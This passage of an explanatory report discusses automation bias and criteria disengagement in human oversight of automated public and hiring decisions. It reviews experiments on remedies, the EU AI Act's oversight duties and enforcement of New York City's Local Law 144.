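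The rule is incomplete, because *p* depends on what the overseer sees. A caseworker who never opens a file always faces a *p* of 5% and so always has a good reason to accept. The overseer therefore also has to decide whether to look. In the example, opening all 1,000 files and overriding every refusal with a duplicate would prevent 30 wrong refusals, saving €60,000, and overturn 19 correct ones, costing €9,500. The net saving is about €50 a file, before counting the caseworker's time. A caseworker who needs five minutes to read the payslips should read them. If getting them from the employer took half a day, accepting the recommendation without them could be reasonable.

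A tribunal that knows how a case ended can easily mistake reasonable deference to an automated output for over-reliance. It can guard against this by asking what the file contained when the decision was made and how much effort it would have taken to check it.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. The €2,000 cost falls on the applicant, while the caseworker may have to write a justification for every override. Signing is then easier even when the payslips contradict the automated output, and the caseworker may know this. From outside, this looks the same as automation bias, but it is a conscious response to how the office has arranged the work.

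### Public officials who do not simply obey

Several studies of public decisions have found that officials do not simply follow whatever a system recommends. If they did, they would follow right and wrong outputs alike and treat every applicant the same way.

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in which participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. Qazi and colleagues left out this comparison, and the result again supports the objection.

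Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. The effect was about the same whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. It did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were on their guard because of a scandal that had just broken, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused families, many of them from minorities, of fraud.

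Selective adherence can look like careful oversight. A caseworker might check the payslips of applicants who seem honest but sign the refusals of other applicants without checking. This caseworker would still override the system fairly often, so an auditor who only counted overrides would see an active overseer. The auditor would have to compare overrides between groups of applicants to find the problem.

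A 2020 study had a more encouraging result. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen, and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

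The study examined real decisions about families, which makes it stronger in one respect than the simulations with students and physicians. The staff could also check the score against the caller's account, which they had heard, and the family's records, which they could look up themselves. A caseworker who received only the system's income figure could not have made these checks.

Judges seem to rely even less on the scores they are given. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk scores have at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions. It finds no sign that judges use the scores as a mental shortcut, and cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the scores' influence declined over time. But a judge who pays little attention to any score will also ignore the accurate ones. The child-welfare study is more informative about oversight, because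 people in it departed from the software more often when it was wrong.

### Where over-reliance is most likely

High volume is an obvious risk because each check takes time away from the next case. The risk is greatest where the system is usually right. If it made one mistake in every 1,000 recommendations, a caseworker who handled thirty files a day would see a mistake about once every seven weeks. In between, every check would confirm the system's answer and seem like wasted effort. We can learn little about this situation from experiments, because they need frequent errors to get results in an afternoon. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong.

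Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who face more information than they can process in the time available may accept an output without verifying it. They also argue that organisations can encourage this by treating a system as authoritative, which signals to staff that they need not check. The direct evidence on workload is weaker. In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the AI assistant appeared to help doctors less when they had completed many consultations in the previous two hours, but the result was not statistically significant.

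Outputs also differ in how hard they are to check. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can inspect that spot in seconds. When a language model proposes a diagnosis in confident prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI helped doctors detect cancers and polyps but did not improve their reasoning about complex cases, though nobody has tested the idea directly. The benefits office could make checking easier by showing the matched payslips next to the income figure, but this and the many other possible remedies each need their own trials.

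Months of using an automated system may weaken an overseer's ability to check its outputs. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study is the only one of its kind that Sánchez found. If the endoscopists' skill did decline, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch what the software misses may find them less able to do so after a few months of using it.

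## What reduces over-reliance, and what does not

Remedies for over-reliance are meant to make people check automated decisions more often or notice more when they do. Researchers have tested many of them, mostly in short experiments, and some that sound obvious had no measurable effect.

### Holding the overseer accountable

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces over-reliance among students in a flight simulation. The students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

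In a simulator experiment, however, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" signals that had never appeared, so an overseer's sincere memory of a check is weak evidence that the check took place.

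In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

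Some participants read only a description of the dashboard. Others also read a warning that similar systems make errors and instructions to check the ratings. The rest read that European law required them to verify the ratings, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

In the first task, participants who read the warning opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 for those who read only the description. Participants who read about their responsibility reported feeling more responsible in a questionnaire, but they opened about 10 pages, which was not significantly more than the description-only group.

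Neither message led to better choices, but every group picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. Participants who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than participants who read only the description did, so a warning can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Accountability for the process or the outcome

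Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder failed because it made people responsible for the outcome. Outcome accountability means that people answer for whether a decision was right, while process accountability means that they answer for how they reached it. A benefits manager would hold caseworkers accountable for outcomes by counting overturned refusals, and for the process by asking which payslips they had compared.

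In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe why many researchers prefer process accountability. Anxiety about results can make people think in less complex ways and cling to earlier commitments. Telling people to get the right answer also doesn't show them how to find it.

If 5% of an automated system's refusals are wrong, a caseworker who signs all of them unread will still be right 95% of the time. A manager who looks only at outcomes may mistake this over-reliance for careful review.

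This explanation does not fit the experiments well. Kupfer and colleagues told participants to expect questions about their reasoning, which is closer to process accountability. The students in the flight simulation improved when they were accountable for accuracy, which is an outcome. In that kind of simulation, though, the gauges are always right, so anyone who wants to be accurate knows what to check.

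Chang and colleagues also found evidence in favour of outcome accountability. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. People accountable for outcomes forecast more accurately than people accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability, however, made people better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

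Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but a caseworker may never learn that a refusal was wrong unless the applicant appeals. Caseworkers therefore learn much less from outcomes, which is a reason to favour process accountability in the benefits office. However, Chang and colleagues note that people who answer for their process may follow standard practice because it protects them from criticism. A caseworker could tick a box marked "payslips checked" without reading the payslips. A manager would learn more by asking for a detail that only someone who had read them would know, such as the dates of the last two payments.

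### Judging the case before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed it for AI-assisted decisions in 2021 and found that it reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. In one version, the system withholds its recommendation until the overseer has recorded a judgement, so the overseer has an independent view to compare with the output.

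Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarizes a study of skin diagnosis led by researchers from that Columbia University department. Nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Those who saw the AI's suggestion first tended to defer to it more, and this was true even of physicians.

But judging first did not help in an experiment with a failing system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians working under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

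The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations to get worse over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with an image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

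Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording themselves before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The two groups did about equally well overall, but in the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

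Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The experiment is better evidence that judging first does not reliably help.

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation lost confidence in their first answers during the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers did not fall significantly. In the last block, their first answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI.

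Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the system's declining reliability without being prompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether anything had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. Under one, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, and under the other, they must do at least as well as the person alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people had done unaided. A hospital that wants "effective oversight" therefore has to decide which comparison matters.

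The experiment has several limits. Participants worked in a laboratory, without patients or other clinical information. The AI always got worse in the same order, and the last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched images, so the researchers could not separate their effects. A real fault would rarely make every output wrong. Tiredness probably does not explain the falling scores, because it should also have lowered the accuracy of the judgments participants made before seeing the AI's recommendation.

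An independent judgement helps only if the overseer is willing to keep it when the system disagrees. According to Columbia DBMI, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice about skin conditions better than medical students did. In the heart-sound study, almost half of the participants had no professional experience, but Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results.

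The type of evidence may matter more. A faint heart murmur leaves room for doubt, but two payslips with the same date and amount can be conclusive. A caseworker who calculated the applicant's income before seeing the system's figure would have a firm reason to reject that figure if the two differed. Nobody seems to have tested whether cognitive forcing works better on such tasks.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers help detect faults that affect many cases by using software to track changes in the results. In the benefits office, a chart could show a sudden rise in refusals long before any caseworker noticed it.

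### Showing which outputs to doubt

Overseers cannot examine every output with equal care, so an office might direct their attention to the doubtful ones. A randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this on 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

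Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also received a nudge, a cue meant to influence behaviour without removing any choice. The nudge included ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Each numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The figure averages all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors and how much from making better use of correct advice.

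The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together. The heart-sound experiment gives a reason to think the traffic light had more effect. Its participants also knew the AI's general accuracy, which doesn't show which individual recommendations to doubt, and they still followed wrong ones.

People may come to over-rely on a traffic light too, because it is itself an automated output. The researchers added the errors in the trial to ChatGPT's answers, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. If several models make the same mistake, the light may stay green. The benefits office could reduce this risk with a simple rule that flags any two wage entries with the same date and amount.

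### A second reviewer and better training

Adding a second person may not double the chance that someone notices an error, because each person may make less effort when the other is there. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka cites a study in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

In another of the NASA studies, 48 students flew the simulated aircraft alone and 96 flew it in pairs. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems. The automated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either kind of error. A parallel NASA study also found over-reliance among two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

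The co-pilots had other work to do and saw the same directives as the pilots. A second caseworker who assessed an application without seeing the system's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision would be a more independent check, but this experiment did not test that arrangement. By contrast, a supervisor who countersigns thirty refusals at the end of the day may assume that the caseworkers already read the files.

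The experiment also compared three types of training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives, some learned that they must, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

Neither the word "Verify" nor the instruction that crews must check had any effect. Crews who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for crews who learned only that they could check, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A directive may give people a moment to remember their training, while nothing on the screen reminds them to look for an event the aid has missed.

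Training about errors might help caseworkers question a wrong refusal, but the office would still need random audits to find a second job that the system failed to detect.

Longer training doesn't guarantee protection against over-reliance. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a 20-hour course and were still misled by wrong advice. Kupfer and colleagues suggest putting errors into a system and telling people which ones they missed, because experiencing a failure may change behaviour more than hearing about one.

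### Explanations

An overseer can in principle check a system's reasons against the facts and reject bad ones, but a persuasive explanation can also make a wrong answer seem right. In the skin diagnosis study, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, though they deferred strongly to explanations they saw before forming their own view.

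If these figures are percentage points, the gains outweigh the losses whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. A company could therefore add explanations, see average accuracy rise and conclude that oversight had improved, even though its overseers had become worse at their job of catching errors.

The form of the explanation seems to matter. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises earlier research. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that showing how much each factor contributed to an answer had the same problem, while showing people comparable examples helped them make better decisions. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could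 notice an inconsistency.

A statement such as "declared income differs from verified income" would give a caseworker nothing to check, unlike the matched payslips themselves.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware that they may over-rely on the outputs, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

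*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends reducing automation bias with "explainability dashboards" and structured override procedures. The research on explanations suggests that such a dashboard would help only if it gave staff something they could check.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that a duty to enable awareness does not adequately address the causes of over-reliance. The Act places this duty on the provider, although over-reliance also depends on the workplace, which the organisation using the system controls. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A regulator can check a manual for a warning but cannot easily establish what an overseer was aware of when signing a refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act draw on research about automation bias and that both providers and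 users be accountable.

The experiments mostly support this criticism. Learning about errors reduced one kind of mistake in the flight simulation but not the other, and a warning led people to open more applicants' pages but not to choose better applicants.

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human oversight obligations unchanged. Annex III uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The Act will take full effect that year, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated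 October 2026).

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendments only bought time. The delay gives standard-setters longer to take account of the research, but it also leaves applicants without these protections for longer.

### Costs in time and acceptance

| Remedy | People tested | Result | Main cost |
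|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Students and airline pilots in flight simulations | Fewer errors among students, no significant change among pilots | Someone has to question the overseer |
| Warning about errors | 93 people, mostly students, choosing job applicants | More checking on some measures, no better choices | A few sentences to read, and possible false confidence |
| Judging first | 48 physicians and medical students classifying heart sounds | No improvement | The overseer has to assess every case unaided |
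| Traffic light for each output | 72 physicians diagnosing written cases | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher | Other models have to rate every output |
| Second crew member | 144 students in a flight simulation | No significant change | Another person's working time |
| Training about errors | The same 144 students | A third fewer wrong directives followed, no fewer missed events | A briefing, probably repeated |

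Judging first takes a lot of time when people handle many cases. If reading the payslips takes five minutes, a caseworker with thirty files a day would spend two and a half hours on this step. The office could limit it to files in which the declared income conflicts with the records, but would then miss errors in the other files. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular practice at judging unaided may preserve diagnostic skills, though their experiment did not measure this.

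People may also dislike the remedies that work. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An office that chose software based on caseworkers' preferences could end up with the design that made them check least. But people do not always dislike having to think first. Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring study in which people who looked at the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first.

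A traffic light takes overseers little time and leaves the decision to them, so it may be easier to introduce. But the trial covered only six cases per physician, half of them with a serious error. If the light stayed green for weeks in a benefits office, caseworkers might stop opening the files.

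## Disengagement from the criteria a decision should meet

Warnings, traffic lights and independent first judgements help only overseers who know what criteria a decision should meet. A caseworker who has never heard of the payslip rule can work slowly and carefully and still send a mistaken refusal.

Criteria disengagement, in the narrow sense used by Nguyen and colleagues, means that the people who build or run a system do not know the standards that apply to it, have no contact with them, or never put them into practice. In a wider sense, it also covers individual decisions in which an overseer stops applying the legal or professional test and uses the system's score instead.

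### How standards fail to reach the people who build and run a system

Sometimes nobody passes a standard on to some of the people who need it. A benefits office's lawyers might send a rule about payslips to the caseworkers but not to the programmers, who work for a supplier in another city.

An organisation can also make a compliance team responsible for its standards. The programmers then assume the compliance team will handle the rules. But the team cannot read the code, so it never learns that the software recommends refusal whenever two income figures differ.

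Other standards reach everyone but are too abstract to apply. If the rule is only that decisions must be fair, a programmer cannot tell how large a difference in income should count against an applicant. Someone has to turn the rule into an instruction, such as "if the figures differ by more than €50, send the file to a caseworker with the payslips attached".

Nobody in these examples decides to break a rule. Software needs a value for every setting, so if the people responsible don't specify one, it uses the programmer's guess or the supplier's default. The software can then apply an unlawful rule consistently, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

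To make the narrow sense usable for auditors, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the people building or operating the system are actively engaging with the standards. For OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they answered no because the project had no compliance requirements and more than 26% of its community plugins contained vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities are weak evidence of disengagement, because a developer who knows a security standard well can still write insecure code.

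### How a score replaces a legal test

Suppose a law entitles people to priority housing support if they have "sufficient need". Caseworkers must consider four factors: low income, dependants, poor health and the risk of eviction. The law does not set weights for these factors, so a seriously ill applicant who is about to be evicted could qualify on those two alone.

The office buys a system that gives points for each factor and recommends support for anyone who scores at least 60.

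| Factor | Maximum points | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Dependants | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Poor health | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Risk of eviction | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 60 |

Applicant A is seriously ill, faces eviction and falls five points short. The score contains several decisions that the legislature never made. Income counts twice as much as any other factor. Illness and eviction together can contribute at most 40 points, so they cannot be enough by themselves. Anything outside the four boxes, such as a relative who has offered Applicant B a room, does not affect the score.

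At first, a caseworker may treat the score as one piece of evidence about whether Applicant A has sufficient need. After a few months, the caseworker may ask only whether the score is at least 60. The office can encourage this without meaning to. The screen shows the total in large type, managers ask about decisions that depart from it, and new staff learn the cut-off in their first week without ever reading the statute.

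This resembles automation bias, but a caseworker with automation bias still cares whether the applicant has sufficient need and trusts the score to show it. If a colleague pointed out the illness and the eviction notice, that caseworker would recognise an error. A caseworker who has disengaged from the criteria would still defend the decision because the score of 55 is below the cutoff of 60.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, describes the same change across public services. Tools that score risks or sort cases replace officials' experience-based judgements with fixed rules, features and thresholds. The tools are meant to make decisions more consistent, but they also move officials away from reasoning about the individual case. The register, however, is better evidence of what the systems do than of how officials behave when using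 them.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a human role can shrink to "a rapid endorsement of a machine-generated option", and that people who treat an output as neutral information may unknowingly adopt the values in it. It also argues that any judgement about delegation needs a baseline. Here the baseline is caseworkers weighing four factors without a score, and they might have treated similar applicants very differently. The office could keep the score for consistency and still require caseworkers to apply the legal test.

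### The values inside a cut-off

Choosing a cut-off also means choosing which mistakes to make. Suppose 1,000 people apply and careful assessment would find 400 of them entitled to support.

| Cut-off | Entitled people refused | People paid who were not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 90 |

Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 prevents 50 wrong refusals and adds 60 wrong payments. If a wrong refusal costs *R* and a wrong payment costs *P*, the lower cut-off is better when

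50 × *R* > 60 × *P*,

that is, when a wrong refusal is more than 1.2 times as bad as a wrong payment. If a wrong refusal costs €2,000 and a wrong payment €500, the lower cut-off saves €100,000 and costs €30,000. An office that keeps the cut-off at 60 is acting as if a wrong refusal were hardly worse than a wrong payment. Perhaps nobody there believes this. The supplier may have picked 60 because it was a round number.

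In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a legal article about AI in American government, Caputo (2026) calls this problem "value laundering". A choice that people could reasonably dispute looks like a technical result once it has passed through a system. Such choices can include how much weight to give each factor, what error rates to tolerate and which trade-offs to make. Caputo adds in a note that scholars had already made the same complaint about scientific advice on political questions.

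Caputo thinks AI is best suited to decisions that apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of cases, such as benefit claims, and most dangerous where the decision is mainly about values. The housing example shows that these two kinds of decision are hard to separate. Whoever set the cut-off has already settled a question of values for all 1,000 applicants, even though each claim may look routine.

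Value laundering can be deliberate, in which case it is blame shifting. For example, an official who wants to cut spending might raise the cut-off to 70 and tell the public that the system found fewer people in need. Value laundering is a failure by default if a programmer set the cut-off at 60 long ago, nobody recorded why, and nobody has looked at it since.

### What happened when developers saw a code of ethics

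One possible remedy is to tell people about the standard a decision should meet. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 situations based on real dilemmas. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an inspection.

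The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In the situation that resembled the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to build the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

This result does not establish that codes are ineffective in general. Both groups had read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, rather than with no mention of ethics. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In some situations, the code had little room to improve decisions. For example, almost all the students in both groups refused to copy company data to a personal drive. Research in other fields is mixed, and several of the studies that McNamara and colleagues review found fewer unethical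 decisions when people had a code.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many developers know the code exists. Of the 105 professionals, 51 had heard of the ACM and 39 knew it had a code of ethics. Yet 100 said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so most of them cared about ethics but did not know of their profession's best-known code.

A news story may have had more influence than the code. When the researchers asked about news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them was willing to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students who were. The researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so those 19 may already have been more cautious. Still, the result gives trainers a reason to try real cases alongside principles.

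The 2026 interviews by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gap persists. Lack of education is an unlikely explanation, since all but one of the interviewees had a master's degree or a doctorate. To find out how many practitioners know the rules that apply to them, researchers would need to survey a representative sample and test what respondents know instead of asking how well informed they feel.

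### New York City's hiring law

Evidence about organisations comes from Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

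For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audit reports and notices. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report, which belong to quite different types of failure.

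| Why an outsider finds no report or notice | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | None |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Criteria disengagement |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | None if it is right. If it is wrong, an honest misreading or a deliberate evasion |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Delay by an employer that knows the rule |
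| It had an audit and withheld the results to reduce its legal risk | Deliberate |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | None |
| It published the documents where few people will find them | Careless or deliberate |

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Some of these employers may have been sincere but wrong. Suppose a company's written policy makes the score one factor among many, but its busy recruiters reject everyone who scores below 70. A lawyer who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that the law did not cover the tool. Because the recruiters have disengaged from the criteria for choosing an employee, the company does not realize that the law on hiring tools applies to it.

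The employers in the study came mainly from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so they may not represent the city's employers. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### When ignoring the law is a calculation

Some employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The audits report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a customary warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to federal regulators and to anyone who wants to sue. The city's penalties for one continuing violation could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more.

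The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. *Null Compliance* leaves the reason open, since the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

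An employer that withholds an audit on legal advice knows the rule. Its failure is deliberate, although it hides evidence from the forum rather than shifting blame onto someone else. An employer can also avoid commissioning an audit so as not to learn its own ratios, in which case its ignorance of whether its tool discriminates is real but deliberate.

A regulator could tell calculation from ignorance by investigating, but New York's has investigated little. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller criticised how DCWP handled complaints and found its reviews of employers' compliance inaccurate. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local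 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives figures from the audit. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. It had received only two complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. The post also claims that most companies covered by the law "have no idea" that it applies to them. This may be true, but the vendor has an interest in saying so.

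### Where criteria disengagement is most likely

Disengagement would be expected in small firms under commercial pressure. An AI researcher whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said that start-ups are just trying to get into the market and "do not really care", because wrongdoing by a small company is hard to notice. This suggests that start-ups are betting that they won't be caught at least as much as it suggests that they don't know the standards. Nguyen and colleagues also found signs that economic pressure reduces engagement with standards, but they left this link out of their framework because only two passages supported it and they required three.

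Disengagement can also arise when the people who build a tool work apart from the lawyers responsible for compliance. Most employers in New York lease their hiring tools from vendors, but Local Law 144 places its duties on the employers. The vendor's engineers can change the model but have no duty under the law to do so, and an employer's lawyers may know the rule without being able to examine the model.

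New or fragmented rules make disengagement easier, because people are unsure what to learn. Unclear or conflicting law was the most frequent theme in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews, with 38 passages. Public agencies face the same difficulty when nobody coordinates them. GovTech, a news site, reports that a New York State audit covering January 2019 to November 2024 found "insufficient central guidance and oversight" of AI at state agencies. The agencies were using AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and detecting fraudulent driving licence applications.

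If the people who chose a system's settings leave without recording their reasons, their successors cannot easily tell a legal requirement from a default. A new manager at the benefits office, for example, finds a cut-off of 60 and has no reason to suspect that it was a guess. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was reducing its expert workforce.

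### Putting the criteria into the work

The most direct remedy is to make the criteria part of the procedure, so that nobody has to remember them. The benefits office could replace its single "approve" button with a field for each of the four factors, and show the score only after the caseworker has filled them in. It could also block any refusal until someone has opened the payslips.

Software applies a rule only at the steps where someone has built it in. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives an example from business insurance. An insurer's staff must refer a customer to a manager before quoting a price if the customer has had more than $250,000 in losses over five years. An automated check finds the losses within the limit and passes the application. A later step adds a $75,000 claim that takes the total over the limit, but nothing repeats the check, so the insurer breaks its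 own policy even though every step worked as designed. The benefits office would have the same problem if it checked an applicant's health once and a medical letter arrived the next day. It would need to repeat the check just before the decision takes effect.

Caseworkers can also start to treat the fields as a new kind of score. If they learn that three ticks out of four mean approval, the office has only replaced one substitute for the legal test with another.

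### Reasons for each criterion

Written reasons are harder to reduce to a count. Caputo suggests that in the highest-stakes cases officials should have to justify a decision in words instead of only accepting or rejecting an output. For Applicant A, a caseworker might write that a hospital letter confirms a serious illness, that the eviction hearing is in two weeks, and that together these amount to sufficient need despite the score of 55. A caseworker who wrote only "score below 60" would not have applied any of the four factors, and a supervisor could quickly see that.

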